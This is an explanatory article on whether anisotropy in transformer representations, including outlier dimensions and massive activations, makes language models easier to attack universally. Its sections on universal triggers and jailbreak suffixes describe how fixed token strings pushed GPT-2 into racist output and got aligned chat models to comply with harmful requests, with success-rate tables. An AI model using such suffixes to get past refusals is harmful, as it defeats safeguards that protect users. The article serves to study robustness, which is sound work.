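# Does embedding anisotropy make language models easier to attack universally?

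## How language models use vectors, and what a universal attack is

Language models are computer programs that estimate which piece of text is likely to come next. They do this with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. In transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, these vectors are spread unevenly across the available directions. Researchers call this anisotropy, and an even spread isotropy. Researchers have also found universal attacks, in which one fixed change, such as a short string of added text, makes a model fail on many different inputs. The two findings may or may not be related. If anisotropy helps attackers, training a model to spread its vectors more evenly should protect it.

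### From tokens to next-token scores

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. To generate text, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot generates its answer in the same way, as a continuation of the user's prompt.

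The calculation in between works on vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it step by step. The model has a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and it starts by looking up the row for each token of the input. Each row has d entries, where d is the model's dimension. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), d is 768.

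The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block carries information between positions: for each token, it computes a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it. The feed-forward block works on each position alone. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that one layer does the following:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

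The value of this running sum at a given layer is the token's representation at that layer. The model's prediction forms gradually in this representation. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained linear maps to read the prediction from every layer of eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the earliest layers, the top-ranked token already matched the model's final top choice at about 20 percent of positions. A fifth of the way through the layers, it matched at about 35 percent.

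After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. The score is the dot product of the rescaled vector and the token's own column in a matrix (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent.

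### Dot product and cosine similarity

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Doubling the second vector to (8, 6) doubles the dot product to 48, although the vector still points the same way.

Cosine similarity removes this effect of length by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling the second vector to (8, 6) leaves the cosine unchanged at 48 / (5 × 10) = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

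In an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) represent words by how often each occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. The cosine between "information" and "digital" is 0.996, and the cosine between "information" and "cherry" is 0.018. Ideally, the vectors inside a language model would also give unrelated texts a cosine near 0. Anisotropy makes this harder, because vectors that point in similar directions have high cosines whatever the texts mean.

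### Text embedding models and chat models

A text embedding model outputs a single vector for a whole text instead of next-token scores, and other programs use that vector to compare, search or classify texts. The layers produce one vector per token, which the model combines in a step called pooling. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), the usual methods are to average all the token vectors or to take the vector of one dedicated summary token. A search system computes the user's query vector and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine with it.

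The same network can do both jobs. *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025) starts from an ordinary language model and uses the final-layer vector at an end-of-text marker as the text's embedding. Another option is to use the vector of the last real token. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that this can work because training on next-token prediction encourages the model to pack the whole context into that vector.

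An attacker can succeed against a text embedding model just by moving a text's vector, for instance towards queries unrelated to the text. To succeed against a chat model, the attacker must also change which tokens the model outputs. Classifiers, which sort texts under labels such as "positive" and "negative", are an intermediate case, because the attacker must move the vector far enough, and in the right direction, to change the label.

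### From image perturbations to jailbreak suffixes

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the classic case the input is a photograph, the alteration is too faint to notice, and the attacker computes it afresh for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one alteration could serve for all pictures. They looked for a single vector v, no longer than a set limit, such that adding v changes the label that a classifier k gives to most natural images x:

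k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of images

Here δ is the share of failures that the attacker will tolerate. The authors found such vectors for all six image networks they tried. Depending on the network, one fixed, barely visible pattern changed the label of 78 to 94 percent of the 50,000 test images. The effect depended on the pattern's direction. On one network, a universal perturbation changed 85 percent of labels, while random vectors of the same length changed 10 percent. The authors concluded that a classifier's decision boundaries near different images must have some geometry in common. The perturbations also carried over between networks. One computed for the VGG-19 network changed more than half of the labels in each of the five others.

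Text can't be altered faintly, because a token is either there or not, so *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) adds tokens instead. It defines a universal trigger as a short, fixed token sequence that pushes a model towards a chosen output when attached to any input from a dataset. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, a single added word cut accuracy from about 90 percent to below 1 percent on pairs where the second sentence does follow. In sentiment analysis, three added words cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. Most of the models tested were older networks rather than transformers. The exception was GPT-2, which produced explicitly racist text in 63 percent of 100 samples when given a trigger. The same trigger led to such text in 58 percent of samples from a version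 of GPT-2 three times as large.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, which gave attackers a new target. A jailbreak suffix is a universal trigger that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to make the model comply. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a small set of harmful requests to make suffixes against open models, whose internals anyone can download. They measured the attack success rate, the share of requests on which the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. On 100 requests not used to make the suffix, the rate was 98 percent for the open model Vicuna-7B and 84 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then tested suffixes from open models on commercial systems, using 388 requests. The success rates below are in percent.

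| Commercial model | Request alone | One suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The column for one suffix measures a universal attack in the strict sense. The right-hand column, which people usually quote, does not, because different suffixes may have worked for different requests. The PaLM-2 figures also use a lenient test, counting an attack as a success if any of eight sampled replies complied. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the table shows that such attacks were possible but gives little information about their success rates on current systems.

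### Transfer, and what the attacker needs

An attack transfers when it succeeds on a prompt or model it was not made for. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) distinguish transfer across prompts, where a suffix made for one request also works on other requests to the same model, from transfer across models, where it also works on a different model. A suffix might succeed on nearly every request to one model and on none to another, so an explanation of transfer across prompts may not explain transfer across models.

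The cases also differ in how much access the attacker needs. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can calculate how a change to the input would alter the output. Wallace and Zou both had this access to the models on which they developed their attacks. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the reply, as with a commercial chatbot. Such an attacker can use what *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) calls a transfer attack, in which they prepare the attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then use it on the target.

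Wallace and colleagues point out that anyone who finds a universal trigger can share it, and others can then use it without the target model's weights or any technical skill. Universality therefore matters for security as well as theory.

White-box access also lets someone who runs the model on their own machine skip the text and add a vector directly to a representation, which is not possible on a hosted service. Gupta and colleagues class these as representation-space attacks, separate from attacks on the input data. Such an experiment can show that some shift in the vectors would break the model, but not that any text would cause that shift.

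### The argument from geometry to vulnerability

In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) applied a geometric explanation to language models. They conjectured that a trigger acts like a vector in the part of the space where the attacker's target text lies, so the model continues from nonsense as it would from meaningful text. In GPT-2, they found that the triggers were closer to the target text than to unrelated sentences, but they compressed the vectors to fewer dimensions to get this result and warned that the picture could be incomplete.

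Under their conjecture, triggers for different topics belong in different regions of meaning. Anisotropy suggests a more general explanation, in which the weakness comes from the shape of the whole space.

1. Representations share a dominant direction or a few dominant coordinates. Either the vectors of all texts contain the same large component, or a handful of their d entries are far larger than the rest.
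2. This gives an attacker one move that works on every input. Since all the vectors have the dominant part in common, a fixed shift along it, or against it, affects all of them alike, and the model's outputs change with them.
3. Added text can produce that move. Some sequence of tokens has this shift as its effect after passing through the layers, regardless of the text around it.
4. Different models share the geometry, so attacks transfer. The dominant part is similar enough from model to model that text which exploits it in one also exploits it in another.
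5. Therefore, more isotropic models would be harder to attack universally. With no dominant part to exploit, an attacker would have to find a separate change for each input.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. Researchers can measure how vectors spread without attacking a model. They have to edit a model's internal vectors to test whether a single shift breaks it on every input, and try actual text to test whether text can cause that shift. To test the claim about transfer, they have to compare the geometry of several models and the attacks that work on them.

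The conclusion is the hardest claim to test because it predicts what would happen if developers changed the geometry. Testing it requires altering a model and then making new attacks against the altered version, since an old attack may fail only because it was made for a different model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this when testing a different defence, retraining an image network on perturbed images. A perturbation had changed the original network's label on 93.7 percent of test images, and a new one computed against the retrained network still changed the label on 76.2 percent.

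## Anisotropy: what the narrow cone is and how it is measured

The argument that embedding geometry makes language models vulnerable starts from the claim that representations share a dominant direction or a few dominant coordinates. But researchers use "anisotropy" for three different patterns, and a measure that detects one can miss another completely.

### Three patterns with one name

The simplest pattern is a mean offset. If the average of all the vectors is far from zero, every vector contains that same large component plus a part of its own. The vectors then point in roughly the same direction, which is what the phrase "narrow cone" describes.

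Another pattern is variance concentrated in a few directions, which can remain even after the mean is subtracted. Principal component analysis finds these directions. It picks the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. In an isotropic set, the variance is the same in every direction.

Finally, a few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, may dominate. An outlier dimension produces a mean offset if its value is large and nearly constant, and a dominant principal direction if its value varies widely. A dominant direction does not require an outlier dimension, however, because it can combine small contributions from hundreds of coordinates. Single activations can be even more extreme, and researchers call these massive activations.

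The distinction matters for attacks because high variance along a direction shows that changing the text moves the vector along it, while a mean offset stays the same whatever the text.

### Average cosine in 768 dimensions

Researchers usually measure anisotropy by drawing random pairs of vectors and averaging their cosines. Suppose the vectors have 768 entries, as in the smallest GPT-2, and every entry is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of 768 products that average zero, and its typical size is √768, or about 28. Dividing by the two vectors' lengths, which are also about 28 each, gives a typical cosine of about 0.036 in size, positive or negative. In high dimensions, unrelated isotropic vectors are almost always close to perpendicular.

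Now add the same vector m to all of them, and let the noise have variance s² per coordinate. The noise averages out of the dot product, which leaves |m|², the squared length of m. The squared length of each whole vector is about |m|² + 768s². This gives:

average cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + 768s²)

The average reaches 0.5 when |m|² equals 768s², for example when the mean of each coordinate is one standard deviation from zero. An offset of that size would look unremarkable in any single coordinate.

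One coordinate can have the same effect. If it equals 30 in every vector and the other 767 have mean 0 and variance 1, the average cosine is 900 / (900 + 767), or about 0.54. If it instead varies with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 30, it holds 54 percent of the variance, but the average cosine is 0. Two vectors with 30 in that coordinate have a cosine of about 0.54, while a vector with 30 and one with −30 have a cosine of about −0.54. Such pairs cancel out, so the average is the same as for noise spread evenly over all directions.

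### IsoScore and the case against average cosine

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, reject average cosine as a measure of isotropy because of examples like this. They define isotropy through the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, and is unaffected by the mean. Average cosine, by contrast, approaches 1 as the mean moves away from the origin and is 0 for data with mean zero, whatever their shape. When they trained models with a penalty on average cosine, the vectors' mean changed but their isotropy did not.

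The measure they build on comes from Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*. It takes the variances v₁ to vₙ along the n principal directions and compares them with a list of equal variances. The published procedure has seven steps, but the algebra reduces to two lines:

k = (v₁ + … + vₙ)² / (v₁² + … + vₙ²)

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

Here k is roughly the number of directions over which the data are evenly spread. If all n variances are equal, k is n and the score is 1. If only one direction has any variance, k is 1 and the score is 0. In nine dimensions, data spread evenly over five directions score 0.5.

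The table shows both measures for the examples above. In the last row, the large variance lies along a diagonal that mixes all 768 coordinates equally, so no single coordinate has a variance above 2.2.

| Set of 768-dimensional vectors | Average cosine | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate | 0 | 1 |
| Mean 1 and variance 1 in every coordinate | 0.5 | 1 |
| One coordinate always 30, the rest even noise | 0.54 | 0.999 |
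| One coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 30 | 0 | 0.003 |
| The same variance along a diagonal | 0 | 0.003 |

Neither measure covers all three patterns. IsoScore ignores a mean offset by design, and it gives the same result whether the dominant direction lies along a single coordinate or along a diagonal. Whether an offset counts as anisotropy is a matter of definition, but the attack argument assumes, among other things, that all vectors share a common component. Testing that argument requires measuring the mean, the principal variances and the individual coordinates separately.

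IsoScore can also be low even when no direction holds most of the variance. If one direction out of 768 holds 8 percent of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the score is about 0.17. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the vectors lie close to a single line.

Sample size also affects the measurement. Rudman and Eickhoff tested IsoScore on artificial 768-dimensional data with a true score of 0.86, and it came out too low unless the sample had many more points than dimensions. Their corrected version, IsoScore*, blends a small sample's covariance matrix with one from a larger sample, which made the estimate much more stable even with 700 points.

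### Word vectors, BERT and GPT-2

Anisotropy also appears in systems older than transformers, such as word2vec and GloVe, which gave each word a static embedding, one fixed vector regardless of context. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined six sets of 300-dimensional English word vectors and found both an offset and concentrated variance. The mean vector's length was between about a sixth and a half of the average length of the word vectors. For word2vec, these lengths were 0.69 and 2.04, which implies an average cosine of only about 0.11 by the formula above. After subtracting the mean, they found that about ten of the 300 directions still had much more variance than the rest. The top two largely reflected how common a word is.

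Mu and Viswanath then subtracted the mean and deleted the top two or three directions. This raised scores on 21 sentence-similarity datasets by 4 percent on average, so the removed components had mostly hurt performance on this task. Isotropy also rose, as measured by what is now called the partition score. This score sums e^(c·v) over all word vectors v for each direction c, then divides the smallest sum by the largest, so 1 means isotropic. GloVe's score rose from 0.065 to 0.6. But Rudman and colleagues showed that the partition score depends on the mean as well as the variances, so we can't tell from this increase how much came from subtracting the mean and how much from deleting the top directions.

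In a transformer, the vector for a word also depends on the surrounding text. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in GPT-2, BERT (a transformer from Google that uses the text on both sides of a word) and ELMo (an older recurrent network). The average was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer.

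Ethayarajh concluded that the representations occupy a narrow cone. We can work out how narrow the cone is from the same formula, because the cosine between a typical vector and the shared direction is the square root of the average cosine. An average cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees, which is not very narrow in the everyday sense, while an average of 0.99 corresponds to about 6 degrees.

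These figures don't show whether variance was concentrated too. Bihani and Rayz (2021) measured this in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*. In GPT-2, the top ten principal components held up to 97 percent of the variance, and in the middle layers most of it was in the top component. In BERT, the top ten held 17 to 24 percent. In XLNet, another transformer, the variance was spread fairly evenly until the last layer, where one component held 66.1 percent. Another model, ELECTRA, roughly resembled the toy example with canceling cosines. Its vectors formed dense clusters that lay apart from one another, so the average cosine was low although the space was far from even.

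Rudman and colleagues found IsoScores below 0.18 in GPT, GPT-2, BERT and a smaller version of BERT. Unlike average cosine, IsoScore did not get significantly worse in deeper layers. This may mean that depth mainly increases the offset relative to the spread, and changes the shape of the spread less. GPT-2's offset is large in some coordinates, with entries of its mean vector ranging from −32 to 198. An entry of 198 adds more than 39,000 to |m|², so a single coordinate may account for much of a high average cosine.

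Rudman and colleagues also computed average cosines and got much lower values than earlier studies. They attributed the difference to sampling noise, because they drew 250,000 pairs and some earlier studies drew only 1,000. But the average of 1,000 independent cosines has a standard error of at most about 0.03, which is too small to explain such a large difference. A difference in the texts or in how the vectors were processed seems a more likely cause.

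### Where the unevenness comes from

The oldest explanation for transformers combines word frequency with the training loss. Let h be the model's final representation at some position. Training then moves the output vector of each token i, the one that the model multiplies with h to get the token's score, by an amount proportional to:

(yᵢ − pᵢ) h

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i, and yᵢ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly every step pushes its vector away from h. If the h vectors at different positions share a direction, the vectors of all rare tokens drift the opposite way. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trace this line of explanation to Gong and colleagues (2018) and Gao and colleagues (2019).

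The same formula suggests that the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. The yᵢ and the pᵢ each add up to 1 over the vocabulary, so under plain gradient descent the steps for all tokens add up to zero. These steps could push rare tokens one way and common tokens the other, but they could not move the mean of the output vectors. The usual optimiser, AdamW, divides each step by an estimate of how large past gradients for that weight have been. This estimate differs from token to token, so the steps no longer cancel and the mean can drift. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) consider these estimates a major cause of anisotropy in embeddings.

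Both explanations concern the vectors that a model stores for its tokens and apply less to the representations that form in its layers. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) identifies a different cause for anisotropy in those representations. An attention block computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. The dot product of one token's query and another's key determines how much the second token contributes to the first token's representation. The block needs some very large dot products to focus on a few tokens. Godey and colleagues observed that queries and keys drift along a shared direction during training, which makes these products large. They also found anisotropy in models that build words from characters and in transformers trained on data other than text. Rare tokens are therefore unlikely to be the only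 cause, although they may still strengthen anisotropy in language models.

The newest account combines token frequency with learning dynamics. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) first tracked how far each token's embedding strayed from its own average position during training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, which predict the next token, common tokens strayed less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In EuroBERT, which learns by filling in masked words, the correlation was about −0.2 in the smaller version and 0.1 in the larger one.

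Their theory treats the representations near a token as points on a curved surface. Within a small distance t, movement along the surface is of order t, while the departure from flatness is only of order t². The weight gradients scale the same way, so early training mostly strengthens directions along the surface. Later layers then depend on these directions, which strengthens them further. Common tokens stay at small t, so the effect should be greatest for them.

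To test this, Bernas and colleagues fitted a small set of directions to activations from the first 30 percent of training in ten models. They compared the gradient along those directions with that along an equal number of perpendicular directions. The squared gradient per direction was usually many times larger along the fitted set. In early training, the ratio was about 11 at the input of the first layer of EuroBERT-610m and about 1,200 at the output of the first layer of OLMo-1B. The ratio was mostly smaller late in training.

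Part of this result follows from how gradients are computed. The gradient of a weight matrix is the product of an error signal and the incoming activation, so it tends to be large where the activations vary most. The experiment supports the idea that training reinforces existing unevenness, but it does not establish how the unevenness begins.

Another possible cause is one-directional attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. Bihani and Rayz found GPT-2 and XLNet more anisotropic than BERT and ELECTRA and attributed this to the direction of context. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, tested the idea by comparing Sheared-Llama-1.3B with a version trained further to use context on both sides. Average cosine rose in every layer, although they had expected it to fall. The extra training may have contributed to the rise, but the result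 shows that strong anisotropy does not require one-directional attention.

### Measurements on recent open models

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) measured the input embedding tables, which supply the vectors for the first layer, in six open models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The right-hand column of the table below is the square root of the average cosine, which by the formula above is roughly the mean vector's length divided by a typical vector's length.

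| Model | Length of mean vector | Average cosine | Mean relative to typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Shravan concluded that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has about 60 times as much anisotropy as the next model, excluding SmolLM2-135M. This compares the lengths of the mean vectors, which depend on scale. Doubling every number in an embedding table would double the length of the mean without changing the angles between the vectors. The average cosine of GPT-OSS-120B is only 0.05, lower than that of Llama-3.2-1B. Its vectors are probably much longer, with lengths around 100 rather than around 1. A few extremely long vectors could also lengthen the mean without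 raising the average cosine much. The figures therefore don't show that its tokens share a direction to an unusual degree. By average cosine, the outlier is SmolLM2-135M, the smallest of the six models.

Low cosines in the input table do not guarantee low cosines in the layers. Feng and colleagues measured the average cosine at each layer of Sheared-Llama-1.3B and Llama 2 7B. It jumped in the second layer, fell back, stayed fairly level through the middle layers and rose again towards the end. A single figure for Llama's anisotropy would therefore depend heavily on which layer was measured.

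Kulkarni and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that not every transformer ends in a narrow cone. They trained 108 small language models in the style of OLMo and found low average cosines between the final-layer representations of the last token in each input. Ethayarajh found the opposite in the last layer of GPT-2. The representations were also similar across the 108 models, although the geometry of the tokens' output vectors varied widely. This shows that a next-token predictor need not have a dominant shared direction in the representation used to predict the next token. However, the models had at most 75 million parameters outside their embeddings, and the measurement covers only one layer and one position, so earlier layers may still be anisotropic.

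### Geometry and performance

*Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) argues that anisotropy harms models, which would give developers a reason to remove it whether or not it helps attackers. The paper covers 18 open models from families that include OPT, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and defines anisotropy as the largest principal variance divided by the smallest. Some researchers estimate a model's ability without giving it any tasks by measuring how compactly it encodes text. Across all the models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.445 with benchmark results, which rose to 0.965 after a correction that reduced the influence of anisotropy.

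This shows that anisotropy distorted the compactness measure. Nobody changed the geometry of any model in the comparison, so it does not show that a more even geometry would improve a given model. The ratio also depends on the smallest variance. In the earlier example with one coordinate always at 30, that coordinate has zero variance, so the ratio would be infinite even though the IsoScore is 0.999. Zang and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to every variance, so the result depends partly on that constant.

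Kulkarni and colleagues controlled their comparison more closely by training all 108 models themselves and varying one setting at a time. They mainly measured the effective rank of the output matrix, which contains the output vectors of all tokens. Like k in IsoScore, effective rank estimates how many directions are in use, and a low value means a few of them dominate.

Models with a higher effective rank tended to predict text better, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, effective rank differed by a factor of two. In one comparison, models whose learning rate ended at 10 percent of its peak had a higher effective rank but predicted text worse than models whose learning rate ended at 1 percent or zero.

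The training settings explained the geometry better than performance did. Larger batches, meaning more text per weight update, raised effective rank, and so did stronger weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. The batch size effect fits the frequency explanation, because common tokens dominate the gradients of small batches. Performance, however, was best at a medium batch size, and the best weight decay depended on model size. Average cosine and the partition score did not reliably predict performance either.

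Kulkarni and colleagues also revisited a failure that low rank had seemed to cause. Small Pythia models get worse towards the end of training, just as their effective rank collapses. A new 14-million-parameter model with nearly the same design as the smallest Pythia showed neither problem. Another version, trained on less text in small batches, had a much lower effective rank but did not get worse.

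Severe collapse did hurt performance when the researchers stored the weights with fewer bits, a common way to save memory. The smallest models with very low effective rank predicted text well with their original weights but much worse after this rounding. The rounding changes a model's weights and not its input, so the result has no direct bearing on universal attacks, but it does suggest that uneven geometry can leave a model fragile in ways that don't show up in ordinary performance figures.

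These findings also limit what we can learn by comparing existing models. Two models that differ in anisotropy will usually also differ in batch size, weight decay or training data, any of which might affect how easily an attacker can mislead them. Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing geometry only between models trained under matched settings. The same caution applies to claims that one model resists attacks better than another because its representations are more isotropic.

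## Outlier dimensions and massive activations

In many transformers, a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest. They account for much of the measured anisotropy, and switching them off can ruin a model. This doesn't show that attackers can exploit them, because switching off a coordinate means editing the model, and most attackers can only choose its input.

### The coordinates behind the high cosines

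A cosine is a sum over coordinates. For two vectors u and v, coordinate i contributes:

uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, which each represent a token with 768 coordinates. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine was 0.885. One coordinate accounted for 76 percent of it, and the top three accounted for 97 percent. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99 percent. The narrow cone that Ethayarajh found in GPT-2 therefore comes almost entirely from a few coordinates.

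If such a coordinate were large but constant, it would raise all cosines about equally, and the most similar pairs would stay the most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by removing the top coordinates and recomputing the cosines, and found that a few coordinates largely determined which tokens looked similar. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 82 percent of the variation in the old ones with one coordinate removed, but only 23 percent with three removed. In layer 11 of BERT, removing one coordinate brought the figure below 5 percent.

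Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. A high average cosine similarity can therefore come from coordinates that have little influence on the output.

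### Switching off outlier dimensions

An experiment from the same year seems to contradict this. Each layer of BERT ends with a step called LayerNorm, which rescales the vector, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates where both numbers were unusually large in many layers, and found two in the base version of BERT. They set the factor and the constant for these coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which changed only 48 numbers in the model.

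Disabling the two outlier coordinates raised BERT's loss on hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct word, so the typical probability fell from about 10 percent to about 1 percent. Disabling two random coordinates instead gave a loss of 2.31. RoBERTa's loss rose more, from 1.99 to 7.85. In versions of BERT trained for particular tasks, disabling both outlier coordinates lowered scores by 21 points in sentiment classification and 44 points in judging how similar two sentences are.

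The models could learn to work without these coordinates. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them before task training instead of after it, BERT lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points on each task. The large losses came from removing coordinates that the rest of the network had learned to rely on.

This also explains most of the apparent conflict with the findings of Timkey and van Schijndel, who edited one late layer at a time. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling the coordinates in the last layer alone did little harm, and that the damage grew as they included earlier layers. The intermediate layers seem to rely on these coordinates more than the final prediction does.

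Kovaleva and colleagues warned of attacks that tamper with the model file. Someone could degrade a model by changing very few weights, and its owner might not notice for some time because the model would still partly work. As a defence, they suggested storing a checksum, a short code computed from the file that can be used to detect any later change. A checksum would not protect against harmful text, which doesn't change the file.

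### Massive activations

Outlier dimensions are large for many tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme pattern that affects only a few tokens. The paper defines an activation as massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, a short input produced about 40,000 activations with a median size of 0.2. Four were massive, at 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.

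These four activations lay in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. None of the coordinates with massive activations in Llama 2 7B or 13B met an earlier definition of outlier features, which requires large values at many tokens. A result about either outlier dimensions or massive activations may therefore not hold for the other.

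Sun, Chen and colleagues then edited the massive activations in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in Llama 2 7B made its perplexity (e to the power of the loss) infinite and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Doing the same to an equal number of ordinary activations did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their average values over 100 texts left accuracy at 68.94 percent and hardly changed perplexity.

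These values evidently have to be large for the model to work, but they don't have to depend on the input. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore compare them to a bias, the constant b in a formula such as y = Wx + b. The largest in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so it varies little across ordinary text.

### Attention sinks

Massive activations are closely connected to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention despite containing little information. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the most attention in 98 percent of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) in Llama and other widely used models. The name comes from work on long conversations. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that in this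 work, perplexity rose by orders of magnitude when a model's memory no longer held the first few tokens, and that keeping just four of them brought it back to normal.

One explanation is that softmax forces the attention weights in each head to add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant to a head, the weight must go somewhere, and it has little effect on a token with constant, nearly empty content. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that a sink contributes almost the same value to other tokens at every position. They then trained a small GPT-2 with an explicit learned bias in its attention blocks. It performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations.

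Researchers have since worked out how the large values arise. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced them to a single layer in each model they studied. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early feed-forward blocks act as amplifiers. For an affected coordinate k and a normalised input h, the output is roughly:

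output in coordinate k ≈ λ (s · h)²

Here λ is a very large number and s is a direction that all the affected coordinates share. Most tokens have almost no component along s, so they don't produce massive activations. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt, which turns it towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

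Before the next blocks receive these vectors, RMSNorm divides each one by its length and multiplies it by √d. Since a few coordinates supply nearly all of the length, all tokens with massive activations end up with almost the same vector, which has a few large entries and the rest near zero. This gives attention heads a fixed target. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) uses this by setting the large values to zero and inserting a precomputed vector in later layers.

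Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different designs. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio (percent) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Element-wise function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
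| Attention with a learned gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 42,365 |

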